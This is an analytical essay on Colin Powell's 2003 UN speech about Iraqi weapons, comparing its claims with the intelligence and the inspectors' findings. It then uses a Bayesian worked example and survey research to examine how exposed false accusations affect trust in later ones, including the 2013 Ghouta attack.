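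Another photograph showed a line of trucks at the Amiriyah vaccine institute two days before inspections resumed. Powell said this was "something we almost never see at this facility". An analyst at the government's imagery agency had looked through earlier pictures of the site, and he and several colleagues had concluded that such activity was routine. He had told his supervisors informally, but they had no procedure for settling the disagreement, and he was surprised to hear the claim in the speech. The analyst responsible for the site did his own review afterwards and still thought the trucks were unusual. Powell may have been right about the trucks, but nobody told him that the specialists disagreed.

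He also said that at the Al-Musayyib depot, Iraq had "literally removed the crust of the Earth" to hide traces of chemical weapons. According to the agencies' report on the image, ammunition depots commonly cleared the ground this way as a fire precaution, though it could also hide evidence.

### Informants and drawings

Powell had no photographs of the alleged mobile biological weapons plants, so he showed drawings based on informants' descriptions, which he called "highly detailed and extremely accurate". The detail made the drawings persuasive, but they showed only that the informants had described something that could work.

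Powell cited four informants. The main one was Curveball, an engineer whom no American agency had vetted. The fourth was an Iraqi major linked to the Iraqi National Congress. The Defense Department's human intelligence service had already issued a warning that the major was a fabricator, and an officer of that service who knew about the warning attended two of the meetings on the speech. The officer told the Senate committee that he had not realised it was the same man, because nobody discussed the source and the draft did not identify which agency he came from.

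A Defense Department employee working at the CIA, the only American intelligence official to have met Curveball, did make the connection when he read the draft two or three days before the speech. In an email on 4 February he questioned several of the sources and wrote of the major that he "was deemed a fabricator. Need I say more?" The CIA official who received the email thought this was an exaggeration, assumed that the agency's analysts would have known of any formal warning, and took no further action. Tenet told the Senate committee that Powell should have heard about such concerns, but "it did not come to the table."

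Powell told the Council that other sources had "corroborated" the eyewitness. Two days earlier, the State Department's analysts had warned that in Iraq's case "multiple corroboration" hardly guaranteed that information was authentic. They were right, because a fabricator or a second untested informant cannot confirm an untested informant's story.

### Six claims compared with the intelligence

The middle column of the table comes mainly from the Senate committee's 2004 report. The committee concluded that much of what the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect".

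| What Powell said | What the agencies' information showed | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq had at least seven mobile biological weapons plants, confirmed by four sources | Nobody had vetted the main source, and another was a recorded fabricator | The main source had lied; searchers found no such plants |
| "Sources" said a missile brigade was hiding biological warheads in palm groves | One informant had said so, and the State Department's bureau found it "highly questionable" | No evidence of biological weapons stocks |
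| Iraq had moved chemical weapons through Al-Musayyib for at least three years, and an informant confirmed the movement photographed in May 2002 | Images showed possible movements only in spring 2002; the informant described August to November | No credible sign of chemical weapons production after 1991 |
| The tubes were far more precise than comparable American rockets required | An American rocket of the same alloy had similar tolerances | The tubes were for rockets |
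| Iraq wanted to make magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges | The old magnets of that weight were of a stronger material; those of the material Iraq now wanted weighed at least twice as much | No attempt to rebuild the nuclear programme |
| Saddam had recently authorised commanders to use chemical weapons | Informants had reported this | No chemical weapons stockpile for them to use |

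The last claim accurately described the intelligence. A careful reviewer who compared the speech with the reports would have approved the claim, as the Senate committee did even after the war. Powell went on to argue that Saddam would not have given such orders if he "did not have the weapons or the intent to use them".

### How the wording became more certain

Powell told the Council that Iraq had a chemical stockpile of 100 to 500 tonnes, a range taken from the October estimate. He called this "our conservative estimate", although the agencies had described the upper end as only possible, and he did not mention how little they knew about the stockpile.

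On biological weapons, the agencies had written "We judge that Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW [biological weapons] agents". Powell said there could be "no doubt that Saddam Hussein has biological weapons" and that he could quickly make "many more". He said drones were well suited to spreading chemical and biological weapons, but left out the Air Force's dissent about Iraq's new drone. On nuclear weapons, he said the United States had "no indication" that Saddam had ever abandoned his programme, which made a lack of evidence that Iraq had stopped sound like evidence that it had continued.

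Powell was more open about the aluminium tubes and acknowledged that experts disagreed about them, but he said that "most" American experts thought they were for centrifuges. The Senate committee found that the four agencies that analysed all kinds of intelligence were evenly split. The estimate had a majority for the centrifuge view only because two other agencies, which specialised in collecting intercepts and images, supported it. Powell did not tell the Council that his own State Department was among the dissenters.

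Powell was more cautious than the October estimate in not repeating the charge that Iraq was again making chemical weapons on a large scale. Joseph Cirincione, a weapons specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, noticed the omission on the day of the speech, and in *Powell Proved Deception, But Not Imminent Threat* (Cirincione, 2003) he pointed out that inspectors had found no sign of such production.

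### How the Council answered

Of the fourteen other countries on the Council, Britain, Spain and Bulgaria praised Powell's evidence and said it showed that Iraq was in breach. The other eleven called for inspections to continue or wanted to wait for the inspectors' conclusions.

- **France.** Foreign Minister Dominique de Villepin proposed doubling or tripling the number of inspectors and offered surveillance aircraft. He did not rule out force, but asked why the Council should go to war when it had not yet made full use of inspections.
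- **Russia.** Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov wanted the information handed to the inspectors at once so that they could check it in Iraq. He said they alone could judge whether Iraq was complying.
- **China.** Foreign Minister Tang Jiaxuan also wanted the inspectors to evaluate the evidence. He said the Council should try for a political settlement while there was "the slightest hope" of one.
- **Germany.** Foreign Minister Joschka Fischer, who was chairing the meeting, said the findings had to be "examined carefully". He argued that the inspectors' presence had already reduced the danger.

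None of these four ministers said Powell was wrong about the weapons. De Villepin said evidence suggested Iraq might have "significant stocks of anthrax and botulism toxin". Fischer said the American findings partly matched what Germany knew, because the two countries exchanged information closely. He did not say which findings he meant, but the story of the mobile plants had come from Germany. If he had that story in mind, he was confirming the American claim with the same source the Americans had used.

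The ministers mainly doubted that the threat justified a war. Cirincione thought most governments already accepted that Saddam was a liar but believed that inspectors and nearby troops were containing him. Cirincione was himself too trusting about the drone, which he considered the only new weapons capability that Powell had clearly demonstrated. Later analysis found no technical evidence that Iraq's drones could deliver banned weapons. RFE/RL (2003) reported the day after the speech that France, Russia and China, each of which could veto a resolution, still opposed military action for the time being.

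Iraq's ambassador, Mohammed Aldouri, spoke last. He complained that he had only a few minutes to answer a 90-minute speech, although the chairman had also asked the other speakers to keep to seven minutes. He said modern technology made it easy to fabricate recordings, which was a poor answer to the calls. He argued more persuasively that the inspectors had already gone to the sites that Bush, Blair and the CIA had named the previous autumn, and had confirmed none of the allegations. He also said that weapons programmes needed large facilities and could not be hidden "like an aspirin pill". In a written reply on 19 February, Aldouri (2003) accused Powell of "blatant lies". He was right that Iraq had no stocks of banned weapons, but he had little credibility after twelve years of false Iraqi declarations.

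### What the inspectors found

By 14 February UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections at over 300 sites and taken some 300 chemical and biological samples. Inspectors had found what Blix called "only a small number of empty chemical munitions" (PBS, 2003) and had begun destroying about 50 litres of old mustard gas. By the end of the month UNMOVIC had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, 44 of them new to the inspectors, according to a UN press release carried by Scoop. These figures exclude the IAEA's separate nuclear inspections.

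The clearest violation involved missiles that Iraq had declared. A panel of experts convened by Blix agreed unanimously that two versions of the Al Samoud-2 could fly further than the permitted 150 kilometres, according to UN News' *No illicit weapons found so far but more 'credible' proof from Iraq* (2003). Iraq objected but began destroying the missiles under UN supervision on 1 March.

Inspectors found little by following intelligence tips. One tip took them to the home of an Iraqi scientist, where they found some 2,000 pages of documents, mostly about enriching uranium with lasers. Powell called this "dramatic confirmation" that Iraq was hiding files in private houses. ElBaradei told the Council on 14 February that the papers concerned work and places the IAEA already knew about, and that nothing in them changed its conclusions. Other tips led Blix's teams to conventional weapons at some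 sites, but to nothing prohibited. Blix concluded that Iraq was moving conventional arms around the country, so a truck leaving a depot was not necessarily carrying anything banned. After the war he said that intelligence tips had produced finds at only three sites, none of them involving WMD.

The inspectors also looked for the mobile plants. Blix planned to use surveillance aircraft to watch for trucks, because intelligence services kept reporting them. On 7 March he told the Council that his teams had visited declared and undeclared sites. They had seen mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment, but had found no sign of weapons work.

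ElBaradei could be more definite about the nuclear programme. At the same session, the UN Security Council's *4714th meeting* (2003), he reported that the IAEA had carried out 218 inspections at 141 sites and found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. His experts had rejected the centrifuge explanation for the tubes, exposed the Niger papers as forgeries, and found that none of the magnets Iraq had declared could be used directly in a centrifuge.

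Blix told the Council that his teams did not know "every cave and corner" and that many old weapons remained unaccounted for. He did not say that Iraq was disarmed. Because he was cautious, both sides could quote him. Powell had opened his speech by citing Blix's complaint that Iraq had not genuinely accepted disarmament.

The inspectors also did not have all the American leads. Powell said the United States was giving them all the relevant information it could. Other officials went further and said the CIA had told inspectors about every suspect site of high or moderate priority, but the Senate committee later found that this was untrue.

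### Could Iraq have fooled them again?

Powell was ready to argue, if inspectors found nothing, that inspectors had struggled to uncover Iraqi weapons programmes before. He said that inspectors had searched Iraq's main nuclear sites in 1991 and seen no sign of a weapons programme before a defector exposed a huge one. UNSCOM had needed four years to make Iraq admit to biological weapons. Blix had headed the IAEA when it failed to notice Iraq's nuclear work in the 1980s.

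This objection was reasonable, and some further evidence for it emerged after the invasion. Inspectors had missed the Iraqi intelligence service's secret laboratories throughout the 1990s and again in 2003. An inspector could easily overlook a small laboratory or a few hidden shells.

The objection was much weaker against Powell's charges. Before 1991 the IAEA had checked only the nuclear material and sites that Iraq declared. By 2003 its inspectors could go anywhere without notice, take samples and study satellite photographs. They also knew the people and buildings of the old programme. A revived nuclear programme would have been harder to hide than a box of papers, and so would an industry that had supposedly made much of a 500-tonne chemical stockpile within the past year.

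A more serious difficulty was that Powell had explained in advance why almost any search would fail. He said that the biological plants were mobile, that the chemical industry looked civilian "even to experts" and had "a built-in alibi", that workers had cleaned the depots before the inspectors came, and that the scientists were too frightened to talk. Each claim was possible, but anyone who accepted them all could dismiss any number of empty sites, so the inspections could confirm the accusation but not weaken it.

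Some of the American claims were specific enough to check, including those about the tubes and the uranium documents, and the IAEA showed that the evidence for these was wrong. That should have reduced confidence in the claims nobody could check, because they came from the same agencies.

By 7 March, Powell had moved to another question. In his *Remarks at U.N. Security Council Meeting* (2003) that day, he said the question before the Council was whether Iraq had made the "fundamental, strategic and political decision to comply". Inspectors who counted missiles and tested magnets had no way to measure such a decision.

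### Why the second resolution failed

On 24 February the United States, Britain and Spain introduced a draft resolution declaring that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity. Resolution 1441 had threatened "serious consequences" without expressly authorising war, and Blair in particular wanted clearer backing. On 7 March the sponsors revised the draft to say that Iraq would have missed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully.

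The wording mattered because the United States or Britain could have vetoed such a conclusion and so ensured that Iraq missed the deadline, whatever the inspectors reported. Blix told the same meeting that verifying the remaining disarmament tasks would take months, not weeks or years. De Villepin said that France would not allow a resolution that authorised the automatic use of force.

To pass, the draft needed nine votes and no veto. The three sponsors could count on Bulgaria, while France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria were against them. They needed five of the remaining six members: Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan. On 5 February, all six had asked the Council to let the inspectors carry on or to wait for their findings. The reports since then had given them little reason to change their minds, because access was improving, Iraq was destroying its missiles, and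 the evidence for the nuclear charge was proving unreliable.

On 10 March President Jacques Chirac said that France would vote against the draft whatever the circumstances. The sponsors withdrew it a week later without a vote and blamed France. The threat of a veto was real, but the sponsors also lacked the nine votes needed to pass the draft. The UN withdrew its inspectors the following day. On 19 March, the day the war began, Blix presented the Council with a plan for the next stage of the inspectors' work, as he recalled in his *Notes for briefing the Security Council on UNMOVIC's Readiness to Resume Operations* (2003).

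### What Powell said afterwards

Powell began to retract parts of the speech a year later. In early April 2004 he told reporters that the evidence for the mobile laboratories no longer appeared "solid", according to RFE/RL's *Powell Says U.S. Intelligence On Iraq Mobile Labs Flawed* (2004). He hoped the WMD Commission would find out how the CIA had come to rely on such sources. In May he said that the sourcing had been "inaccurate and wrong, and in some cases deliberately misleading", and that he regretted it. When asked about the effect on American credibility, he said, "Does it affect credibility? Sure," according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *State Dept. warned of errors in case-for-war speech*. He was still Secretary of State, and his department continued to defend the decision to invade.

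In a television interview in September 2005, after he had left office, Powell said that some people in the intelligence agencies had known the sources were unreliable and had not spoken up. "That devastated me," he said. He had good reason to complain about the intelligence on the mobile plants, since the warnings about Curveball and the Iraqi major had not reached him. But his own department's analysts had objected in writing to many other claims, and he had used some of those claims anyway.

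Powell gave a similar answer in December 2006, when an interviewer asked about Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law. Powell had told the Council that Iraq admitted making the nerve agent VX only after Kamel defected in 1995. He had not mentioned that Kamel also told UN officials he had ordered all of Iraq's chemical weapons destroyed. Powell replied that he had known only what the intelligence agencies told him.

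The Intercept argues that Powell "consciously deceived the world", but it is fairer to say that he believed the main accusation and knowingly overstated some of the evidence for it. The Intercept's best evidence is the altered telephone call and his claim about the tubes' precision, which his analysts had told him was wrong. His chief of staff, Larry Wilkerson, also recalled him wondering aloud how they would all feel if half a million troops marched across Iraq and found nothing. He evidently feared that the weapons might not be there, but the remark does not show that he knew there were none. He had spent days removing claims that he thought too weak, which would have been odd if he had believed the whole case was false. He later blamed bad sources and silent officials, but neither explains the words he added to the second recording.

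## How one false accusation changes the weight of the next

Powell acknowledged in 2004 that the intelligence on Iraq had damaged American credibility. It is harder to say how much one exposed mistake should matter, because every accuser is sometimes wrong, and other governments cannot easily tell whether a mistake was bad luck or a sign of habitual carelessness.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, offers a way to think about how one false accusation changes the weight of the next. The example below uses round numbers to make the reasoning easy to follow. They are not estimates of how often the United States or anyone else is right.

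Suppose an audience thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a certain state is cheating. Careful and careless accusers both accuse 90 per cent of cheating states, but careful ones also accuse 10 per cent of innocent states, while careless ones accuse 50 per cent. The audience cannot tell which kind of accuser it is hearing, but at first it thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the accuser is careless.

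The audience should therefore expect this accuser to name 14 per cent of innocent states (nine-tenths of 10 per cent plus one-tenth of 50 per cent). Out of 1,000 states like this one, 200 would be cheating and the accuser would name 180 of them. It would also name 112 of the 800 innocent ones. Of the 292 accused states, 180 would be guilty, so an accusation raises the probability of cheating from 0.20 to about 0.62:

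(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.14) ≈ 0.62

If the accusation turns out to be false, the probability that the accuser is careless rises from 0.10 to about 0.36, because a careless accuser is five times as likely as a careful one to accuse an innocent state. If it then accuses another state, which the audience also thought 20 per cent likely to be cheating, the audience's estimate of that likelihood rises only to about 0.48. A government that acts when cheating is more likely than not would have acted on the first accusation but would not act on the second, even if the evidence behind the second was just as good.

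| What the audience has seen | Probability that the accuser is careless | Belief in cheating after the next accusation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| One exposed false accusation | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Two exposed false accusations | 0.74 | 0.36 |
| One false accusation, then restraint towards one innocent state | 0.24 | 0.54 |
| One false accusation, then restraint towards three innocent states | 0.09 | 0.63 |

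Even an accuser known to be careless would raise belief that a state is cheating from 0.20 to 0.31, because it still accuses guilty states more often than innocent ones. An accuser that named 90% of guilty states and 90% of innocent ones would not change belief at all. It therefore matters a great deal whether foreigners think the United States was mistaken about Iraq or lied.

An accuser's bad record weakens its next accusation less when the accused state already looks guilty. If the audience thought beforehand that there was a 50 per cent chance the state was cheating, one exposed mistake would lower the effect of the next accusation only from 0.87 to 0.79.

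The example may also overstate how much the Iraq failure revealed about the accuser. Iraq was secretive and had cheated for years, so even a careful accuser could easily have misjudged it. Suppose a careful accuser would wrongly accuse such a country 30 per cent of the time and a careless one 60 per cent. A false accusation would then raise the probability that the accuser was careless only from 10 to 18 per cent. Foreign intelligence services that had made the same mistake had some reason to judge the Americans this leniently, but anyone who knew how the CIA handled Curveball or the aluminium tubes had reason to be harsher.

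### How an accuser regains trust

In the example, an accuser cannot repair its reputation by being right next time. Careful and careless accusers both catch 90 per cent of real cheats, so a correct accusation is equally likely from either and is no evidence of which one made it. By this reasoning, American intelligence did not show that it had become more careful when it correctly forecast Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

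In the example, a careful accuser leaves 90 per cent of innocent states alone and a careless one only 50 per cent, so not accusing a state that proves to be innocent is evidence of care. A false accusation is stronger evidence of carelessness, and it takes three such cases of restraint to make up for one exposed mistake.

Restraint is also hard to see, because audiences don't notice the accusations a government decides not to make. To credit the restraint, they would also have to learn that the suspected state was innocent. A government could show restraint by announcing that it had investigated a suspicion and found nothing, or by withdrawing a charge before it was forced to. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports more than a year after the invasion, too late to count as restraint.

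The most important assumption here is that both kinds of accuser catch real cheats equally often. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim 2025) instead gives each source a single accuracy figure, which is both its chance of accusing a guilty state and its chance of clearing an innocent one. A source that accused half of all innocent states would therefore catch only half of the guilty ones. If the worked example used this assumption, one correct accusation would restore exactly as much trust as one case of restraint.

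The better assumption depends on why an accuser is careless. Analysts who do not check their sources will probably miss real cheating as well as imagine it, so they deserve some credit when they are right. But an accuser that demands less proof will tend to catch more cheats than a careful one, so a correct accusation would count slightly against it. The agencies' work on Iraq had both faults, so it is unclear how much credit they should get for later successes.

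### The cost of staying silent

An accuser that fears repeating the Iraq mistake may say nothing about a state that really is cheating. In the worked example, a careful accuser judging 100 states would catch 18 of the 20 cheats and wrongly accuse 8 of the 80 innocent states. If it demanded so much proof that it accused only 2 per cent of the innocent states and half of the guilty ones, it would wrongly accuse six or seven fewer innocent states but miss eight more cheats.

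Once the audience understood the new standard, it would find accusations more convincing, and each would raise its belief that the accused state was cheating to about 86 per cent. But the absence of an accusation would be less reassuring, because the chance that an unaccused state was cheating would rise from about 3 per cent to about 11 per cent.

A high standard of proof protects innocent states but lets some cheats escape accusation, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what follows an accusation. If it leads to war, sparing an innocent state may be worth missing several cheats. If it leads only to an extra inspection, wrongly accusing a state does little damage, and the high standard does more harm than good.

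Concern for reputation tends to make an accuser too reluctant to speak. In the example, careful and careless accusers both miss 10 per cent of cheats, so a missed cheat does not suggest carelessness even if it comes to light, whereas a false accusation does. An accuser that cared only about seeming careful would therefore never accuse anyone. In practice, people also blame intelligence agencies for failing to warn them, which gives agencies a reason to speak up.

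American agencies underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991, then overestimated it in 2002. An agency that thinks mainly about its latest failure could easily go from overestimating one weapons programme to underestimating the next.

### The same accusation from two accusers

In October 2024 Chaudoin and Lim tested how people react to accusations from sources they trust or distrust. They surveyed 1,704 people in India, 1,702 in South Africa, 1,672 in Indonesia and 1,664 in Turkey. They chose these countries because none is firmly aligned with the West or with its adversaries, so public opinion there might change.

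All participants read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. A randomly chosen control group read nothing more. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of committing war crimes during the invasion. A third group read the same sentence, but with the accusation coming from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which prosecutes individuals for war crimes. All participants then rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

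The control group's average was 68.7. The American accusation lowered it by 2.1 points. The ICC's accusation lowered it by 0.3, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. The difference between the two effects was small but statistically significant.

Chaudoin and Lim had asked people beforehand how likely they thought it was that Russia had broken the laws of war, and how much they trusted each accuser. The table splits respondents at the midpoint of their own country's answers and shows how many points each accusation added or subtracted.

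| Earlier view of Russia | Earlier trust in the accuser | Accusation by the United States | Accusation by the ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely guilty | Low | −4.4 | −3.0 |
| More likely guilty | High | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Less likely guilty | Low | −3.2 | −0.8 |
| Less likely guilty | High | −0.3 | +2.8 |

Only the two large American effects, both among people with low trust in the United States, are statistically significant by the usual standard. The ICC's largest effects come close. Even people with relatively high trust in the United States did not become more convinced that Russia was guilty, possibly because they had already heard the accusation many times.

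In the worked example, an accusation can never lower belief in a state's guilt, because even the careless accuser is more likely to name a guilty state than an innocent one. By the same logic, an accusation can backfire only if people think the accuser is wrong more often than right. Chaudoin and Lim's model allows for this by treating trust as a count of past successes and failures. Someone who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a state is guilty will raise her estimate to 43 per cent after an accusation if she credits the accuser with three correct claims and one false one. She will lower it to 8 per cent if she counts one correct claim and three false ones.

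People may not reason this way. Some may just dislike agreeing with the United States, and Chaudoin and Lim acknowledge that most experiments of this kind cannot distinguish this dislike from calculated distrust.

Accusing Russia also changed how much people trusted the accusers. Trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 points out of 100 among people who read its accusation, although nobody had shown the accusation to be false. Trust in the ICC rose by about 1.8 points among people who read the ICC's accusation. Chaudoin and Lim warn that the United States could fall into a "doom spiral", in which each disbelieved accusation makes the next one harder to believe. This is possible, but they measured trust only once, in the same survey that presented the accusations, so they did not test whether the effect lasted or grew.

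The researchers suggest that people may assume a court investigates and weighs evidence before accusing anyone, and they advise governments to make accusations through international organisations. An inspection agency might have the same advantage, but the researchers did not test one. The ICC's advantage was also modest, since its accusation did not persuade the respondents as a whole.

The American accusation had even less effect on support for policies. It changed average support for sanctions on Russia and for aid to Ukraine by less than a tenth of a point on five-point scales, too little to distinguish from zero. But support for sanctions fell by about a fifth of a point among people who thought Russia guilty but distrusted the United States.

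Chaudoin and Lim's experiment provides little evidence about the effect of Iraq because they did not ask about it. They found that people who thought the United States had broken the laws of war in the previous five years trusted it less, but those five years began long after the invasion of Iraq. They also compared a government with a court, so the results cannot show whether people distrust the United States in particular or any government that accuses a rival. They cite other research in which Indian respondents reacted against Chinese attacks on the United States, which suggests that the problem is not unique to the United States.

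In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) tested how replies from accused states affect the American public and about 300 members of elites around the world. According to Chaudoin and Lim's summary, the replies generally made people less willing to punish the accused state, though a rebuttal from an international organisation undid some of the effect. A state accused by the United States can reply by mentioning Iraq, which is easy and requires no evidence about its own conduct.

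### What people said about Iraq's weapons

Polls taken soon after the invasion come closer to measuring the effect of the weapons claims. In *A Year After Iraq War* (2004), the Pew Research Center asked people in nine countries whether American and British leaders had mostly lied about Iraq's weapons or mostly been misinformed by bad intelligence. Majorities in six countries said the leaders had lied, including 82 per cent in France and 69 per cent in both Germany and Jordan. The share was 41 per cent in Britain and 31 per cent in the United States.

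Half of respondents in France, and about four in ten in Turkey, Pakistan and Russia, said the leaders had known that Iraq had no weapons. The official inquiries found little to support this belief, but an audience would have to hold it to dismiss the next American accusation altogether.

At least half the respondents in every country except the United States also said the war had left them less confident that America was trustworthy. The figure was 82 per cent in Germany, 78 per cent in France and 58 per cent in Britain. The question was about the war as a whole, so the results do not show how much of the lost confidence was due to the false claims rather than the invasion or the occupation.

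Pew's figures for favourable opinion of the United States help a little with this, because they include polls from before the searches failed.

| When Pew asked | Turkey | Russia | Germany | France | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2002 | 30% | 61% | 61% | 63% | 75% |
| March 2003, around the start of the war | 12% | 28% | 25% | 31% | 48% |
| May 2003, after Saddam's fall | 15% | 36% | 45% | 43% | 70% |
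| March 2004 | 30% | 47% | 38% | 37% | 58% |

The steepest falls in favourable opinion of the United States came before March 2003, as people reacted to the approach of war. Nobody had yet searched occupied Iraq, and most governments still thought it had weapons. By May 2003 opinion had recovered somewhat in all five countries. Between then and March 2004, as the searchers found nothing, it worsened again in Britain, France and Germany but kept improving in Russia and Turkey. The discovery that the accusation was false may well have contributed to the decline in western Europe, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. People can also come to like a country more without believing its leaders. In Russia favourable opinion of the United States rose by 11 points over those months, yet 61 per cent of Russians said American leaders had lied.

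### Trust since then

Foreign opinion of the United States recovered after President Bush left office, which suggests that Iraq did no lasting damage to America's general reputation abroad. *Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) shows that people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain had much more confidence in President Obama than in Bush. In 2022, nineteen years after the invasion, 83 per cent of Canadians called the United States a reliable partner.

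By the spring of 2026 only 35 per cent of Canadians called the United States reliable. Across the 36 countries in the survey, a median of 47 per cent called it reliable and about 50 per cent called it unreliable, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). Most people disapproved of how President Trump was handling tariffs, Greenland and the war with Iran that began that February. These are much likelier reasons for the fall than Iraq's missing weapons.

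Opinion of the United States has also become more closely tied to opinion of its president. The median correlation between the two across 23 countries rose from 0.31 in 2017 to 0.55 in 2026 (1 would be a perfect match), according to the Pew Research Center's *In Trump's second term, international views of U.S. are increasingly linked*. None of these polls measured whether people would believe an American claim based on secret intelligence.

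Polls on Americans' confidence in their intelligence agencies give results that depend heavily on the question. In a 2023 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 18 per cent of American adults had a great deal of confidence in the agencies, 49 per cent had some, and 31 per cent had hardly any. *Iraq WMD failures shadow US intelligence 20 years later* (Arab News, 2023) cites these figures in discussing the "lasting damage" done by the Iraq claims, but they do not show that Iraq caused the lack of confidence.

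Americans look more trusting in a series of University of Texas surveys. *Public Attitudes on U.S. Intelligence (2023-2024)* (Busby, Nguyen and Slick, 2026) reported that 62 per cent of Americans in 2024 thought the agencies played a vital role in protecting the country. Eighty per cent thought they were effective at discovering the plans of hostile governments, which is close to the task they failed at in Iraq. But YouGov's *Trust in Government Agencies* (2026) found in February 2026 that 36 per cent of Americans thought the CIA untrustworthy and 26 per cent thought it trustworthy. People can think an agency is necessary and good at its job and still doubt that it tells the public the truth.

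Party loyalty affects these answers too. During Joe Biden's presidency, between 69 and 73 per cent of Democrats called the agencies vital, compared with between 51 and 67 per cent of Republicans. In 2024 Millennials, many of whom were teenagers or young adults when the Iraq war began, were the least likely generation to call the agencies vital, at 52 per cent. The war may have contributed to this, but so may the revelations of Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, who showed in 2013, when Millennials were also young, how much of the world's communications the American government could intercept. Slick, Busby and Burns (2019), reporting on an earlier round of the same surveys in *Public Attitudes on US Intelligence*, acknowledged that they had not asked people why they held their views or which events might change them.

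Low trust in American claims has several causes, and few studies separate the effect of Iraq from the others. It is reasonable to think that the intelligence failure made later accusations harder to believe, but nobody can say by how much. Researchers could isolate its effect by showing people the same accusation with and without a reminder of Iraq.

### Past honesty or present interests

Scholars of international relations disagree about whether such reputations last. In *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), the political scientist Anne Sartori argued that they do. Others are less likely to believe a state's next threat if they have caught it bluffing, and because states know this, they usually tell the truth, even when a bluff might work. In 1950, for example, American leaders dismissed China's warnings that it would enter the Korean War. Sartori attributed this partly to earlier Chinese threats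 over Taiwan that had come to nothing. She also argued that a state gains credibility by giving way honestly on lesser issues, much as an accuser in the worked example gains trust through restraint.

Daryl Press reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Calculating Credibility*, published the same year. He examined what leaders said to each other in private during crises and found that they judged a threat by whether the adversary had the power to carry it out and enough at stake to want to. They paid little attention to whether the adversary had kept its word before. Between 1958 and 1961, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly set deadlines over Berlin and let them pass. According to Press, Western leaders took his threats more seriously over time because Soviet nuclear forces were growing.

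Both books are about threats, which a government assesses by predicting what the other state will do. When it hears an accusation, it wants to know whether the claim is true, and American military power is no evidence of that. Past accuracy should therefore matter more for accusations than Press found it did for threats. Sartori's argument fits accusations better, although it is about honesty, and an honest accuser can still be careless.

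Press's argument is more useful for explaining what governments do after they have decided what to believe. A government may endorse an accusation it privately doubts because it depends on American protection, or reject one it believes because it trades with the accused state or fears that the accusation will lead to war. In February 2003 France and Germany largely shared the American suspicion that Iraq had banned weapons but opposed the invasion. A government that rejects an American accusation today may likewise be protecting its own interests, even if it cites Iraq as the reason.

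## Warnings about attacks in Syria and Ukraine

After 2003 the United States and Britain made two serious accusations that proved correct, and people cited Iraq against both. In August 2013 they accused the Syrian government of killing hundreds of civilians with a nerve agent. In the winter of 2021–22 they warned that Russia was about to invade Ukraine. Iraq seems to have weakened British politicians' willingness to attack Syria more than their belief in the evidence against its government. Several allied governments disbelieved the warning about Ukraine, but Iraq was not their only reason.

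### The attack on Ghouta

Early on 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held area on the edge of Damascus. Three hospitals received about 3,600 patients with symptoms of nerve agent poisoning in less than three hours. UN inspectors were already in the city investigating earlier reports of chemical attacks. President Obama had said a year earlier that using such weapons would cross a "red line". He and the British prime minister, David Cameron, now began to prepare air strikes.

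Britain published its assessment first, on 29 August, as a short letter from the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee with a page of key judgments. In *Syria* (2013), the committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible. It reasoned largely by elimination: a chemical attack had clearly taken place, the rebels could not have carried out one on that scale, and the government had used chemical weapons at least 14 times before. It acknowledged having only "a limited but growing body of intelligence" about who was behind this attack, and it saw no obvious reason for the government to attack on such a scale while UN inspectors were in the country.

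The Irish Times' *British report on attack is informed speculation* criticized the British letter for adding nothing to what outside experts had already concluded from the videos. The letter gave readers very little new evidence, but the public evidence was already strong.

A day later, the White House released a much more detailed assessment, the *Government Assessment of the Syrian Government's Use of Chemical Weapons*, which expressed "high confidence" that the Syrian government had carried out the attack. It reported that satellites had detected rocket launches from government territory about 90 minutes before the first social media report of a chemical attack. It also described an intercepted conversation in which a senior official confirmed the use of chemical weapons and worried that the UN inspectors would find evidence. The White House did not release the recording or the satellite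 data. It put the death toll at 1,429 without explaining how it had arrived at such a precise figure. The British committee had said "at least 350".

Independent investigators soon supported the main accusation. Human Rights Watch's *Syria* (2013) found that the evidence strongly suggested government forces were responsible. The UN inspectors reported in September that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin, though their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired the rockets.

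In January 2014 Richard Lloyd, a former UN weapons inspector, and Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cast doubt on one detail of the American case. They calculated that the main type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres, so it could not have come from the heart of the government-held area on the White House's map. They warned that faulty technical intelligence could have led to an unjustified attack. The government could still have been responsible, because its troops also had positions much closer to the places that were hit. But the calculation showed that the White House could be right about who was guilty and still give the public a poor account of how it knew.

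### What British politicians said about Iraq

Cameron recalled the House of Commons on 29 August, before the United States had published its assessment. He asked members of parliament (MPs) to agree that a response to the attack might "require military action", and promised a second vote before any British forces took part. Ed Miliband, who led the opposition Labour Party, proposed an amendment that also left open the use of force but required "compelling evidence" that the Syrian government was responsible, a report from the UN inspectors and a vote in the Security Council. MPs rejected the amendment by 332 votes to 220 and then Cameron's motion by 285 to 272, according to UK Parliament's *House of Commons debate on Syria* (2013). Cameron was the first prime minister since 1782 to lose a vote on military action.

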